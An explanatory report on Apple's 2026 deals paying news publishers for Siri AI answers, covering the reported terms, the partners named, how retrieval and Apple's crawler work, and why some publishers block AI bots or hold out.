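# Apple's deals with news publishers for Siri AI

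## What was reported in August 2026 and what Apple signed in November

In November 2026 Apple announced agreements with more than 20 news publishers that let Siri AI, the rebuilt version of its voice assistant, use their journalism in its answers. The agreements are content licences, contracts in which a publisher lets a company use its articles for stated purposes, usually for payment. In August, Alexandra Bruell had reported in the Wall Street Journal that Apple was seeking multiyear deals with publishers and proposing to pay them when the assistant used their content. The offer was unusual because large AI companies have mostly paid publishers a guaranteed fee, which they owe regardless of how much content they use.

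Apple has confirmed the partnerships and named many of the partners, but has not published any of the terms. The reported financial details come from unnamed sources.

### The assistant

Apple (2026) introduced Siri AI on 8 June and described it as an entirely new version of Siri, the iPhone's voice assistant since 2011. Siri AI runs on Apple Intelligence, the company's family of AI models and features. According to The Next Web's *Apple wants to pay publishers per use, not per year*, Apple rebuilt the assistant on a custom version of Google's Gemini model.

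In June, Apple showed Siri AI finding a hotel confirmation number in an old email and answering a question about what was on the screen. The feature that concerns publishers is what Apple calls "broad world knowledge", in which the assistant looks up current information on the web and writes an answer from it. Apple's examples were the time and place of the next solar eclipse and the date of a musician's local concert. The same feature answers questions about an election or a bank failure, and the user can ask follow-up questions without opening a news site.

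Developers could test Siri AI from the day it was announced. Apple released it to the public in English on 14 September with iOS 27, the year's new iPhone software, a date it had given at its autumn iPhone event, according to Engadget's *Siri AI will be available in French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish*. Apple added more languages on 26 October. When it announced the publisher deals five weeks later, it still labelled the assistant a beta, a public version that the company does not yet call finished.

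### Training and retrieval

An AI licence can cover two different uses of an article, and its price and risks depend on which use the publisher has sold.

Training sets an AI model's internal values before anyone asks it a question. A program runs the model on an enormous body of text and, passage by passage, adjusts billions of numbers so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. Each article shifts those numbers slightly, along with millions of other texts, but the finished model does not contain the article as a document that someone could open. The model learns nothing from training about events after its developers collected the text.

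Retrieval happens after training, when a user asks a question. If a user asks what a court decided this morning, the system searches for relevant documents, finds two or three reports of the ruling, and gives the model their text along with the question. The model writes its answer from this text. This process doesn't change the model's internal values, and it lets a model whose training ended months ago describe the ruling. Retrieval also works on old articles. The system might search a newspaper's archive to answer a question about a 2015 trial, so a licence that covers past reporting isn't necessarily a licence for training.

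OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and others have signed deals with publishers to train their models, to supply accurate real-time information, or both, as PCMag's *Siri AI Needs Access to the News* noted in August. The Next Web made the same distinction about Apple's own history, pointing out that buying the right to train on an archive is different from buying the right to answer questions about current events.

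The distinction also helps explain the form of Apple's offer. Paying publishers according to how much of their content the assistant uses suits retrieval far better than training. A retrieval system can log the pages it fetches and the answers they go into, and a company can base payments on that log. Training leaves no comparable record, because the effect of one article cannot be separated from the effects of all the others.

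### Bruell's report of 12 August

People familiar with the talks told Bruell that Apple had approached publishers over the preceding months about multiyear agreements to give Siri AI access to current news and information. Some of them said that Apple had proposed "a variable compensation plan", which would pay publishers when their content is used, and had discussed "a possible nine-figure budget for the payments". Mendes quoted the Journal's sentences on both points in *Apple seeks publisher deals to give Siri AI better access*.

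Bruell did not name any of the publishers, as Bonifacic (2026) pointed out the next day in *Apple is reportedly turning to publishers for help with Siri AI*. Apple declined to comment to the Journal and, according to The Next Web, did not respond to the technology site TechCrunch. In August, the public had only an unconfirmed account of a proposal, from either Apple's side or the publishers', with no document to support it.

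The Journal described a nine-figure sum, meaning at least $100 million and less than $1 billion, as a possible budget for all the payments together. Some coverage presented it as the price of a single contract. Mendes opened with "content deals worth up to nine figures" before quoting the passage about a budget. The headline of Katz (2026), *Apple Eyes 9-Figure Deals to Pay Publishers for AI Content*, has the same error, though the article describes the budget correctly.

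The mistake was easy to make because single deals of that size do exist. News Corp's agreement with OpenAI may be worth more than $250 million over five years, according to a Variety report cited by The Next Web. But if Apple's total budget were exactly $100 million and it split the money evenly among the 21 partners it later named, each would get a little under $5 million. That figure is only a guide to scale, because payment by use would not divide the money evenly and Apple has more partners than those 21. The passage Mendes quoted also gives no period for the budget, which would be worth much less per year if it covered a contract of several years.

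The Journal disclosed its own interest in the subject. Its owner, News Corp, has a commercial agreement to supply news through Apple's services, and the Journal was one of the first titles in Apple News+, the subscription bundle of newspapers and magazines that Apple launched in 2019. Since Bruell named no publishers, readers could not tell whether Apple had approached News Corp. The Next Web did not think the tie made the reporting wrong, and noted that nearly every outlet covering AI licensing is also negotiating such deals. Apple later signed publishers for the purpose Bruell had described, which supports the article's main point.

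Apple had tried to license news for AI before. In December 2023 the New York Times reported that the company had offered deals worth at least $50 million for the right to train its models on news archives, and had approached Condé Nast, NBC News and IAC, which then owned *People* and other magazines. Some publishers were pleased that Apple had asked at all, but others were lukewarm and found the terms "too expansive", according to MacRumors' *Apple Wants to Partner With Major Publishers to Train AI* (2023).

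The Journal's August report mentioned earlier Apple deals that included training rights, so some agreements did follow at some point. Apple had a further reason to want good sources by 2026. MacRumors' *Apple in Talks to Pay Publishers for News Content* mentioned that its earlier feature for summarising news alerts had produced false headlines.

### The announcement of 30 November

Apple made the deals public in a press release on Monday 30 November. Apple called them "commercial partnerships" and named 21 publishers and news organisations, a count that matches the one in Welch (2026), in *Apple Partners With CNN, Associated Press on Siri AI Push*. Grouped by home country, they are:

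| Country | Partners Apple named |
|---|---|
| United States | Associated Press, The Atlantic, Axios, CNN, Condé Nast, Hearst, Los Angeles Times, Newsmax, People Inc., Sports Illustrated, USA Today Co., The Washington Post |
| Canada | The Globe and Mail, Postmedia, Toronto Star |
| United Kingdom | BBC, The Guardian, The Telegraph |
| Australia | Australian Broadcasting Corporation |
| New Zealand | RNZ |
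| South Korea | The Chosun Daily |

Several of these companies own many publications. Condé Nast owns *The New Yorker*, *Wired* and *Vogue*, and Postmedia is a Canadian newspaper chain. Apple listed four of USA Today Co.'s local papers as examples: *The Arizona Republic*, *The Detroit News*, *The Indianapolis Star* and *The Tennessean*. The Associated Press is a news agency that sells its reports to other outlets, so its copy already appears on many sites outside the list. Of the companies in the 2023 talks, Condé Nast and People Inc., the publisher of *People*, are on the list, but NBC News is not.

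Apple's list doesn't include the Wall Street Journal or the New York Times, but their absence proves little. Apple introduced the list with "such as", ended it with "and many more", and said other publishers would follow. Either newspaper could have refused, still be negotiating, or have signed without being named, or it might never have had an offer. Only a statement from the newspaper or Apple would settle which.

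The publishers on the list are mostly English-language. South Korea is the only country in the table where most people do not speak English as their main language, although Siri AI also works in French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish. Apple named no partner based in France, Japan, Brazil, Spain or Latin America. Some of the big American groups publish foreign editions, which may fill part of the gap if the contracts cover them. Apple promised to add global and regional publishers as the assistant reaches more users, to provide "locally relevant news content".

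Apple said its partners are providing "past and real-time reporting", which it will integrate into the assistant's broad world knowledge answers. It also said that responses include "links to the sources referenced to generate the answer", so that a user can tap through to the publisher's own site or app. That matters to publishers. Reuters' *Apple Taps News Publishers to Power Responses From Siri AI* (2026) placed the announcement in the context of their falling referral traffic, the visits that come through links on other services, and their growing legal efforts to stop AI companies from using their work without permission. Apple did not explain in the release how the assistant picks the articles it uses or whether its links lead to the right ones.

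Apple did not state in the release that it pays the publishers, though the word "commercial" implies it and press coverage has taken it that way. The Information's *Apple Pays Publishers From a Revenue Pool to Improve its Siri AI* cites two people familiar with the deals, who said Apple has set aside a pool of money and pays publishers from it according to how much of their content the assistant uses.

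This matches what Bruell's sources described in August and is the best evidence that the signed contracts include the proposal, but it is thin because the claim comes from two groups of unnamed people, who may overlap. Scire (2026), in *Apple will pay publishers to feature news in Siri AI answers*, also wrote that payment would depend on use, but relied on The Information and on earlier coverage of the August talks. Apple did not reply to Scire's request for comment.

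The two accounts also differ slightly on how publishers are paid. In August, the sources described payments when content is used, which could mean a fixed price for each use. With a payment pool, the company sets aside a sum in advance and divides it among publishers, so one publisher's share can shrink when the assistant uses more of another's work. Nobody has reported whether the pool is the nine-figure budget described in August or some other amount.

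### Who can use it

Not everyone who owns an Apple device can use Siri AI, which matters to every partner if Apple pays by use. On the iPhone, the assistant requires an iPhone 15 Pro or a later model. For the six languages it also requires version 27.2 or later of Apple's software, and Apple does not offer it to children under 13.

Siri AI's audience is further limited by where it is available. In the European Union, it does not work on iPhones, iPads or Apple Watches, although owners of Macs and Vision Pro headsets can use it. Apple blames the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that requires the largest technology platforms to open parts of their systems to competitors. The European Commission says the safeguards Apple proposed do not meet the law's requirements, according to The Next Web. Apple said in November that it was working with the EU to find "a path forward", but gave no date. In June,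 it had also ruled out launching in China until it worked through the regulatory requirements there.

Apple also sets a daily limit on features that depend on models running on its servers, including Siri AI. The limit varies with the complexity of the request and demand on the system. 9to5Mac reported that most plans of iCloud+, Apple's paid storage subscription, will include increased access. News questions count toward the same limit as a user's other requests to the assistant's server models, and Apple has not said how many of the questions Siri AI receives are about news.

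### Terms that remain private

The announcement gave no financial details, as Telecompaper's *Apple signs up news publishers to support Siri AI responses* noted, so both the size of the pool and the amount any one publisher expects from it are undisclosed. Apple also hasn't said how long the contracts last. Bruell described the deals Apple was proposing in August as "multiyear," but the signed agreements may differ from those proposals or from one another.

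Nobody outside the deals knows what counts as a use. The assistant might fetch five articles, write its answer mainly from two and show links to three. Apple could pay for every article fetched, for those used in the answer, for those linked, or only when somebody taps a link, and the money would go to different publishers under each rule. In August The Next Web called this definition the place "where the money lives", but the November release did not include one.

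Apple also wrote that partners' reporting "will be integrated" into answers, but did not say when this begins for each publisher. Siri AI's answers on the day of the announcement may or may not have drawn on licensed articles, so early tests of the assistant are unreliable evidence of what the deals have changed.

Finally, Apple did not say whether it has the right to train its models on the partners' articles. It described the partnerships only as a way to answer users' questions, which suggests retrieval. At least some of its earlier deals with publishers included training rights. The new contracts could include them, exclude them, or vary by publisher.

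## How a news article reaches a Siri AI answer

When someone asks an iPhone, "What happened in Toronto today?", Siri AI has to interpret the request, choose a model to handle it, search for recent reports, select passages, write an answer and attach links. Apple has publicly explained the first steps and said a little about the links. It has published almost nothing about how the system chooses between articles from different newspapers, so that part of this account is based on how retrieval systems usually work.

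### From question to answer

Apple executives explained the assistant's design to reporters on 8 June, a few hours after announcing it. According to TechRadar's *This is how Apple built 'a Siri that's profoundly more capable'* (2026), speech recognition first turns the spoken question into text. Software called the System Orchestrator then builds a prompt, the text a model receives as input, and sends it to a model on the phone or a server.

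The orchestrator can also look things up. In 9to5Mac's *Craig Federighi details Apple's collaboration with Google for Siri AI*, Federighi, Apple's head of software engineering, said it can draw on actions inside the user's apps, an index of personal content, and whatever is on the screen. For current events, he said, Siri AI bases its answer on Apple's World Knowledge Service, which the company had built over many years. In a demonstration described in Tom's Guide's *Apple's Craig Federighi on Siri AI* (2026), Siri AI gathered from text messages what people were bringing to a lunch, then used the World Knowledge Service to find drinks that would suit the food.

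Siri AI answers some questions without web sources. In *How Siri AI Could Change Search*, Lara (2026) ran eight searches for office products in the June test version. Two produced an Apple Maps card with no web sources: one for a named shop's chairs and one for office supplies "near me". None of the searches was about news, but the results show that Siri AI sorts requests by type, so a newspaper can appear only if Siri AI sends the request to the web.

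Siri presumably needs information from the web to answer the Toronto question, so Apple receives a search. According to Apple's *Search & Privacy*, a notice dated 26 October 2026, the company may receive and store the user's request "or a subset of it" in such cases, but does not link the search to the user's Apple account. Retrieval systems commonly rewrite the question at this point. Few articles contain the words "what happened in Toronto today", so a system might look for "Toronto" among articles published since midnight. Apple has not described any rewriting beyond the phrase "a subset of it".

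Search engines build an index in advance that records which pages contain which words, because reading the whole web for each question would take too long. Many also store a list of numbers for each passage, calculated so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. A search for "transit strike" can then find an article about subway workers walking out, even if the article never uses that phrase.

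The search engine then ranks the matches. Apple lists five factors that its search may use, without fixed weights: how people have engaged with the results, how well a page matches the search terms, the number and quality of links from other pages, the user's approximate location, and the design of the page. The list is probably incomplete, because it omits the publication date, and a question about today's news is hard to answer without it.

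A model can take in only a limited amount of text, and more text makes it slower and more expensive to run. Retrieval systems therefore tend to cut the top articles into passages and keep the few that best match the question. Dozens of sites may carry the same Associated Press report, and a system that removes duplicates has to choose one site's copy. Apple has not explained how Siri AI selects passages or handles duplicates.

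The model then writes the answer from these passages. Apple describes this step in general terms, saying that pages it has crawled may supply "additional context and up-to-date content" to its models. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, identified the design as retrieval-augmented generation, the usual name for combining search with a model this way.

The source links come last. In some systems, the model marks the passage each sentence draws on as it writes. Others match sentences to passages afterwards, or list everything the model received. Apple hasn't said which method it uses. In June it wrote that answers "may include links to sources", and in November it said that they do.

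Siri AI linked to its sources before the publisher deals. In June, Lara found a Sources panel that listed a dozen review sites for a question about chairs for tall people. When Lara added a height and a $400 budget, both the recommended chairs and the sources changed. A follow-up question about Toronto could likewise replace one newspaper with another.

### Gemini and the three levels of processing

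The models behind Siri AI come from a partnership that Apple and Google announced in January 2026. Bloomberg has reported that Apple pays about $1 billion a year for a custom Gemini model. Apple had not confirmed that figure when Search Engine Journal repeated it in June.

Apple describes five models, two of which run on the device. The smaller has 3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The larger has 20 billion but uses 1 to 4 billion at a time, and works only on Apple's more powerful devices. The other three run on servers. They are a general-purpose model that Apple calls its "workhorse", an image model, and AFM 3 Cloud Pro, which handles the most demanding tasks.

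It is less clear how much of Gemini these models contain. Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice president of AI, said Apple had "refined" four of the five using the outputs of Google's most advanced Gemini models. MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026) took this to mean distillation, in which developers train one model to imitate another's answers. Lara described the same four as customised versions of Gemini. Apple's own phrase, "custom-built in collaboration with Google", fits either account.

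Publishers have more reason to care about the search system than about where the models came from. Federighi said Apple uses none of the models Google deploys to its customers, and that Siri AI's knowledge base is not built on Google Search. Search Engine Journal pointed out that nothing Apple has published connects a site's visibility in Gemini with its visibility in Siri. A newspaper that does well in Google's AI answers can't assume it will do well in Apple's.

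The Next Web described three levels of processing. Simple tasks stay on the phone, and moderately complex ones go to Private Cloud Compute, servers that Apple designed to process a request without storing the user's data. The third level is a large Gemini-based model on Google Cloud. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* treats the two server levels as one system. Apple has extended Private Cloud Compute to Nvidia chips in Google's data centres, and says it still controls the software there and keeps the same privacy requirements.

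The Next Web reported that the model on Google Cloud has 1.2 trillion parameters. That number is doubtful because *Apple's Foundation Models Will Be Gemini*, an article from the time of the January announcement, drew on press reports that gave the same figure for a model meant for Apple's own servers. A more capable model, possibly on Google's servers, was to follow.

Apple has not said which level handles news. It includes Siri AI among the features that rely on server models and have daily limits, which suggests that servers write at least some of the answers. A phone could also, in principle, download a few passages and summarise them itself.

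### Whose index, and what Applebot collects

Siri AI appears to search Apple's own index. 9to5Mac reported without qualification that it uses Apple's web search and not Google's. Federighi's statement was narrower, since a service can have its own foundation and still use some outside data. Apple already had an index of billions of websites by August 2024, according to a document mentioned in a headline on Search Engine Roundtable, a site that covers search engines.

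Apple fills its index using Applebot, a crawler that automatically visits web pages and copies them. Apple uses the copies for search in Siri, the Safari browser and Spotlight, the search box built into Apple devices. Apple says it may also use them to help answer world knowledge questions and to train its models.

Applebot follows robots.txt, a file that lists which pages of a website crawlers may visit. If the file has rules for Google's crawler but none for Applebot, Applebot follows those rules. Apple's system is opt-out, so if a publisher has set no rules, Apple can use its free articles in answers and in training.

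Applebot-Extended is a name that a publisher can list in robots.txt to stop Apple from training models on what its crawler, Applebot, has collected. It does not crawl pages itself. A newspaper that blocks Applebot-Extended still appears in Apple's search results, and Siri AI can still answer questions from its articles. To stop Siri AI from using the articles this way, the publisher has to add a nosnippet tag to each page or mark the page as paywalled. The table shows the effects under the June 2026 version of Apple's rules.

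| Publisher's choice | Apple's search results | Siri AI answers | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse Applebot | Site drops out | No new crawling for answers | No new crawling for training |
| Refuse Applebot-Extended | No change | Apple may use the page | Apple may not use the page |
| Add nosnippet | Title only | Apple may not use the page | Apple may use the page |
| Mark the page as paywalled | Page can still appear | Apple may not use the page | Apple may use the page |

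A publisher loses the most by blocking Applebot, because its articles disappear from search in Spotlight, Siri and Safari. PPC Land noted that many sites have blocked Applebot-Extended. One reason may be that doing so doesn't affect how they appear in search. The nosnippet tag removes the description under a page's title. No setting lets a free news site keep that description but stay out of AI answers.

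The nosnippet tag and the paywall mark also apply to whole pages, so a publisher can't offer Siri AI the opening paragraph and withhold the rest. They work only on the publisher's own site, so if another site carries the same article, Apple applies that site's settings to the copy. All of this depends on Apple following its published rules, and whether those rules are legally binding is a separate question.

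Apple changed its rules, mainly those on retrieval, when it announced Siri AI on 8 June 2026. It added the passage about AI answers and the rule on paywalled pages. In an older version, Apple had already said that nosnippet would stop it from generating a "description or web answer", but had not mentioned AI models. PPC Land wrongly reported that the statement about training was also new. Search Engine Roundtable's *Apple Updates Applebot Docs* had quoted the same sentence about a year after Applebot-Extended appeared in 2024.

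### What a licence could add

Under those rules, Siri AI could use free articles before any publisher had signed a deal. A licence could allow more, but Apple's November announcement supports only some of the possibilities.

The evidence for what the deals cover is clearest for older reporting, because Apple named it in the announcement. Apple didn't say how far back that reporting goes, or whether publishers will supply archives that Applebot, its web crawler, cannot reach. Applebot can already find many old articles on open pages.

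Apple also promised "real-time" reporting but hasn't said how it will receive the articles. A crawler finds a new article only when it revisits the site, and Applebot slows down when a site has trouble responding. Apple keeps copies of pages to avoid unnecessary visits, so it might hold an early version of a story that the newspaper has since corrected. With a direct feed, the publisher would send Apple each article and correction as it was published. News agencies have long supplied newspapers this way, which makes a feed plausible, but Apple hasn't mentioned one.

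Paywalled articles could be the most valuable addition. The June rules keep them out of answers if the publisher has marked them. Several partners, including The Atlantic, The Telegraph and The Globe and Mail, sell subscriptions, and a contract could let Siri AI answer from their paywalled articles. Apple did not mention paywalls in November, so nobody outside the deals knows whether any partner agreed to this.

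A licence might also let Siri AI show more of an article, such as long quotations or photographs. Apple said only that reporting would be "integrated" into answers, which could mean anything from a single fact to several paragraphs.

Apple also did not say whether a partner's article now ranks above an equally relevant one from a publisher without a deal. The ranking factors Apple listed in June do not include a licence, but that list predates the announcement. For the Toronto question, such a preference could put the Toronto Star, a partner, ahead of a local news site that reported the same event first.

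### Where a use could be counted

If Apple pays by use, as The Information's sources said, it has to decide when an article counts as used, and the number of articles it pays for depends on that choice. Suppose the search about Toronto finds 30 articles. The system gives the model passages from eight of them, the answer contains facts from five, the Sources panel links to four, and the user taps one.

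Articles are easiest to count when the system retrieves them, but that total would include articles that contribute nothing to the answer. The system can also log which articles it gives to the model, but if the model runs on Private Cloud Compute, Apple has to count them without breaking its promise not to store or see users' data there. It would probably have to collect totals for each publisher without keeping users' questions.

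Working out which articles the answer reflects is much harder. A program would have to compare each sentence with the passages the model received, and several newspapers may have reported the same fact. If five of them gave the number of people injured in a fire, Apple could credit all five, the first to publish, or the one whose wording is closest. With older events, the model may also have learned the fact in training and would have written the same sentence without the article.

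Links and taps are easier for a publisher to check. It can ask Siri AI questions and see which sites the answers link to, and its servers record the visits that follow a tap. But Search Engine Journal noted in June that Apple had not said how those visits would be identified, so a publisher might be unable to tell them from other traffic. Siri AI also works through AirPods and in cars, where listeners may hear the whole answer without seeing a link. They can reopen the conversation later in the Siri app, but a count of taps would miss listeners who never do.

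The closest thing to a documented count is in Apple's privacy notice, where Apple says it may give publishers "non-personal, aggregated data about websites used to provide Search responses". Such data would suit a contract that pays by use. But the notice refers to websites, not individual articles, and Apple doesn't define "used" there either.

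## What Apple, the publishers that signed and those that hold back want

Apple wants reliable news for its assistant, and the publishers that have signed with it want income, readers and some control over their work. Publishers that block most crawlers want much the same things, and several of them sell licences to AI companies. The two groups differ mainly over what price and terms they will accept.

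### Apple's reasons

On 30 November, Apple gave two reasons for the deals: they would make Siri AI's answers "even more timely and accurate", and they were part of its "long-standing support of the journalism industry".

The model writes from whatever articles the search finds, so if Apple can draw on more good newsrooms, the model is less likely to have to rely on a press release or another site's hasty rewrite.

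Apple's past problems with AI news summaries and Siri may also have motivated the deals. Apple withdrew its AI summaries of news alerts for more than a year after they produced false headlines, according to MacRumors' *Apple in Talks to Pay Publishers for News Content to Power Siri* (2026). MacRumors saw this as an incentive to get news right in Siri AI. In May 2026, Apple settled a class action over the assistant's delayed release for $250 million, according to a Variety report cited in Inquisitr's *Apple brings CNN, BBC and AP journalism into Siri AI* (2026). Apple mentioned neither episode when it announced the deals, so both motives are inferred.

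Apple claims to support journalism, but its record is mixed. MacRumors noted that some publishers disliked their Apple News+ deals and left. Others stayed and have now signed deals for Siri AI as well.

Apple has not publicly explained why it would pay by use, but there is a good case for it. To set a guaranteed fee, Apple and a publisher have to guess what the publisher's articles will be worth to an assistant that the public has had only since September. If they guess wrong, one of them loses for the length of the contract. Payment by use avoids the guess and sends more money to the newsrooms whose reporting answers people's questions. Apple could also add small publishers more easily, because it could apply one formula to all of them instead of negotiating a fee with each. That would suit its plan to sign more regional outlets.

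The arrangement also limits Apple's risk. Apple would pay little under a fixed price per use if few people asked Siri AI about the news, and a pool of the kind The Information described would cap its costs even if news questions became very popular. Apple plans to charge for expanded access to its server-based features, so some of the heaviest users may eventually help cover the cost of their questions. It has not linked that income to payments for publishers.

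Legal risk may be another motive. Thesis9's *Why Is Apple Paying News Publishers for Siri AI?* (2026) argued that paying for access and linking back makes a lawsuit less likely and gives Apple licensed material it can point to. Apple may also be worried about losing access to articles, because Siri AI relies on Apple's own index and a growing number of publishers are closing their sites to crawlers they have not approved. A contract would keep the articles coming if a publisher later closed its site to other crawlers.

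### What the partners hope to gain

The Associated Press was the most direct about money. In *AP news is now available through Siri AI*, chief revenue officer Kristin Heitmann called for commercial models that "both protect intellectual property and provide fair compensation". She said AP supplies media outlets and, increasingly, technology companies, as people get information from more and more platforms.

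This decision is easier for AP than for a newspaper because AP already sells its reports to other outlets, and Apple is one more customer. A newspaper that sells subscriptions has to consider whether people who get its reporting through Siri AI will still subscribe.

In a statement quoted by Inquisitr, the BBC's Peter Archer wrote that "trusted, impartial journalism has never been more important" as people turn to AI to follow events. The BBC gets most of its income from a fee that British households pay, and it has a public duty to inform them. If some of those households ask Siri AI their questions, the BBC has reason to want its reporting in the answers, even if Apple pays little.

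CNN said its agreement fits an AI strategy "that ensures the safeguarding of its intellectual property". Although the deal gives Apple access to CNN's journalism, a contract can limit what Apple does with the articles, and a paid contract supports the principle that AI companies should pay for news.

If a publisher with a free news site doesn't sign, Siri AI can still use its articles without paying unless the site opts out, and opting out makes the site less visible in Apple's search. Even a modest payment may look attractive compared with either option.

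Michael Reed, the chief executive of USA Today Co., said that Apple "understands that accurate answers start with trusted journalism". He presented the deal as an extension of a relationship that already covers the App Store, Apple Podcasts, Apple News and Apple News+. A publisher that reaches so many readers through Apple's products may be reluctant to turn Apple down, although Reed did not say so.

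Heitmann's statement also contains the words "accurate answers start with". The two companies may have used shared talking points or chosen the same phrase by chance. All four statements come from companies announcing or defending a new deal, so they are good evidence of how the partners want the public to see it. They are weaker evidence of how much the partners expect to earn, and none gives a figure.

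For many partners, Apple's money would add to income from other AI deals. OpenAI has agreements with AP and Condé Nast, and CNN has one with Google. CNN said it was also talking to other companies. Thesis9, drawing on TechCrunch, also listed OpenAI's deals with The Atlantic and Axios, Google's with The Guardian, and Meta's with USA Today. It mentioned a reported agreement between AP and Anthropic in November.

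Once a newsroom has paid for an article, supplying it to another AI company costs very little. A publisher can therefore gain from a small licence, as long as the licence doesn't reduce its other income. Having several buyers also helps a publisher negotiate, because one that depends on a single technology company has to accept whatever that company offers.

Thesis9 cited an India Today report that partner publishers can leave if the deal does not work financially, and can refuse to let Apple train models on their stories while still appearing in answers. Thesis9 could not confirm either term. Apple already offers every website a similar choice about training through Applebot-Extended, but a contract would be harder for Apple to change than its published rules. The right to leave would matter more, because it would let publishers try payment by use without committing to it for years.

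### The case for holding back

A publisher missing from Apple's list has not necessarily refused to sign. The arguments for holding back come mostly from executives talking about AI companies in general, and some of those executives work for companies that license content to Apple's competitors.

Deck (2026), in *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots*, reported that Dow Jones, the News Corp subsidiary that publishes the Journal, now disallows every bot it has not approved. Its chief development officer, Nolly Evans, said Dow Jones uses the policy to tell other companies that they "must negotiate and partner directly with us for content access".

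Price is one reason for a publisher to wait. If Apple pays by use, the publisher bears the risk that Siri AI will rarely use its articles. A guaranteed fee would shift that risk to Apple, which is far larger and controls how often the assistant shows news. Other AI companies have offered fixed payments, so a publisher can reasonably question why it should accept a variable one.

Josh London, who runs the professional business at the news agency Reuters, complained in Digiday's *Reuters and Time adopt bot-blocking whitelists to rein in AI crawlers* of an "imbalance" between the value Reuters provides to the companies behind AI crawlers and the value it gets back. "Our content costs money to create," he said, and access to it "must be earned".

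Holdouts also fear that the assistant will replace visits to their sites. Evans told Deck that bot traffic was growing at an "astronomical" rate while human referrals and traffic to news sites were "being curtailed". A newspaper can show visitors to its site advertising, ask for their email addresses or offer them subscriptions. If Siri AI fully answers their questions, people may have no reason to visit. The licence fee then has to cover the revenue lost from those visits as well as the use of the article.

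TechRepublic's *Apple in Talks to Pay Publishers for Siri AI Content* mentioned reports that Reddit, the discussion site, had reviewed parts of its AI partnership with Google as AI-written search answers changed the economics of web traffic. Reddit is not a news publisher, but it faces a similar problem because Google, while paying for its content, also answers questions that might have brought people to its site.

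An early, cheap deal could also weaken a publisher's position with other AI companies. One might cite Apple's price as the going rate. A company the publisher is suing might use the same figure to argue that the articles are worth little. The New York Times, which is suing OpenAI and Microsoft, would have to weigh that risk.

News Corp's chief executive, Robert Thomson, said in a November CNBC interview quoted by Deck that "principled companies want to have an agreement" and "unprincipled companies don't". He said News Corp would try to persuade AI developers to pay for its journalism, "or we'll sue you". The company has already sold OpenAI a licence, so its objection is to unpaid use.

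Holding out works best for a publisher whose reporting Apple can't easily replace. If one newspaper stays away, Siri AI can still get the result of an election from AP, the BBC or CNN. It can't as easily get the newspaper's own investigation until other outlets repeat the findings, and even then it would have a second-hand account. As more agencies and national newspapers sign, the remaining publishers lose bargaining power over routine news but keep more over exclusive work. The trade magazine *Editor and Publisher* also raised the question of negotiating power in *Apple strikes AI deals with national, international and local news publishers*.

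### Refusing crawlers by default

Most websites that restrict bots list the ones they don't want, but new bots keep appearing. Known Agents, a company that tracks bots, counts more than 2,000 related to AI, and most English-language news publishers restrict only a fraction of these in robots.txt. A publisher that blocks by default instead lists the bots it accepts and refuses all others.

Dow Jones made this change in May 2026, before Apple announced Siri AI in June, but it became public only with Deck's report of 24 November. It applies to all the company's consumer news sites, including Barron's and MarketWatch. Evans explained the policy as a response to bots that summarise or otherwise benefit from the company's work without a deal, and did not present it as an answer to Apple's offer.

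The Journal's approved list has more than 60 bots, including search engine crawlers and three OpenAI bots. It is unclear from Deck's description whether Applebot is on the list. Applebot collects pages for both ordinary search and AI answers, so a publisher could reasonably treat it as a search crawler or an AI bot.

A site that blocks all but approved bots might admit Applebot if it approves Google's crawler, because Applebot follows the rules for Google's crawler when a site has none for Applebot. Pages marked as paywalled would still stay out of Siri AI's answers.

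Reuters and Time began blocking by default in the same month as Dow Jones. Two other publishers had done so earlier, and both later appeared on Apple's list of partners.

| Publisher | Change to default blocking | Bots it admits | Named by Apple as a partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Atlantic | End of 2025 | Those with a licensing deal and those that bring significant traffic | Yes |
| People Inc. | Start of 2026 | An approved list, backed by technical blocks | Yes |
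| Dow Jones | May 2026 | More than 60 at the Journal | No |
| Reuters | May 2026 | Those that offer a "fair value exchange" | No |
| Time | May 2026 | About 70 | No |

The table shows that blocking bots and licensing content can be parts of the same strategy. A publisher blocks all bots, then lets in those from companies that pay or send readers. The block may not be what led Apple to negotiate with People Inc., because Apple had approached the owner of *People* magazine in 2023, long before the block.

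London told Digiday that Reuters allows bots for licensing, traffic, site operations, and advertising or other income. Its file allows some bots from Amazon, Google, Bing and Yahoo, and one from ChatGPT. Reuters had monitored bot traffic for two years to learn which bots it could block without losing revenue, and London said the change had not reduced visits to the site.

Blocking bots also saves publishers money, because they pay to deliver pages to bots as well as to people. Alphonse Hardel, who leads content licensing at Reuters, said the savings from reduced bot traffic could almost cover the blocking company's fee.

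Time has a more commercial interest in letting some bots in, because staying out of AI systems altogether would mean giving up a possible source of income. Its chief operating officer, Mark Howard, said AI bots treat Time as an authoritative site, and that "there's value in that". Time is developing a product to advise brands on how they appear in AI answers, and being treated as authoritative helps it sell that advice.

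A robots.txt file can't enforce any of these policies because it is only a request, which crawlers can ignore. TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI bots, reported that 30% of AI bot scrapes in the last quarter of 2025 went against explicit instructions. Hardel accepted that the file is "non-binding" but said it invites companies to discuss access. Reuters can also check its server records against a published list when it looks for unauthorised copying.

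People Inc. goes further and blocks bots. When it switched to allowing only bots on an approved list, the number it blocked rose from roughly 2,100 to more than 30,000, according to Lindsay Van Kirk, its senior vice president of innovation. Van Kirk doesn't expect to stop every scraper, but aims to make copying slower and more expensive so that a licence becomes the better choice. The switch broke the company's email syndication for about five minutes because People Inc. had forgotten that syndication services automatically check links before publishing.

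Cloudflare, which delivers and protects pages for many websites, has made technical blocking available to publishers that lack People Inc.'s resources. It sits between a website and its visitors, so it can refuse to deliver pages to crawlers it recognises. In 2025 it stopped admitting AI crawlers by default and began requiring website owners to opt in, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Cloudflare blocks AI bots from scraping web content without permission*. The magazine put Cloudflare's share of the web at about 20%.

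Cloudflare also began testing "pay per crawl", which lets publishers charge for access to their sites, whereas Apple's reported arrangement pays them when their work is used. If an AI company copied an article once and used it in 1,000 answers, the publisher would earn one fee under pay per crawl but could earn something for every answer under payment by use. If the company never used the article, the publisher would still earn a fee from Cloudflare's system but nothing from Apple's. Publishers also set the price under pay per crawl, while Apple reportedly decided the size of its own pool.

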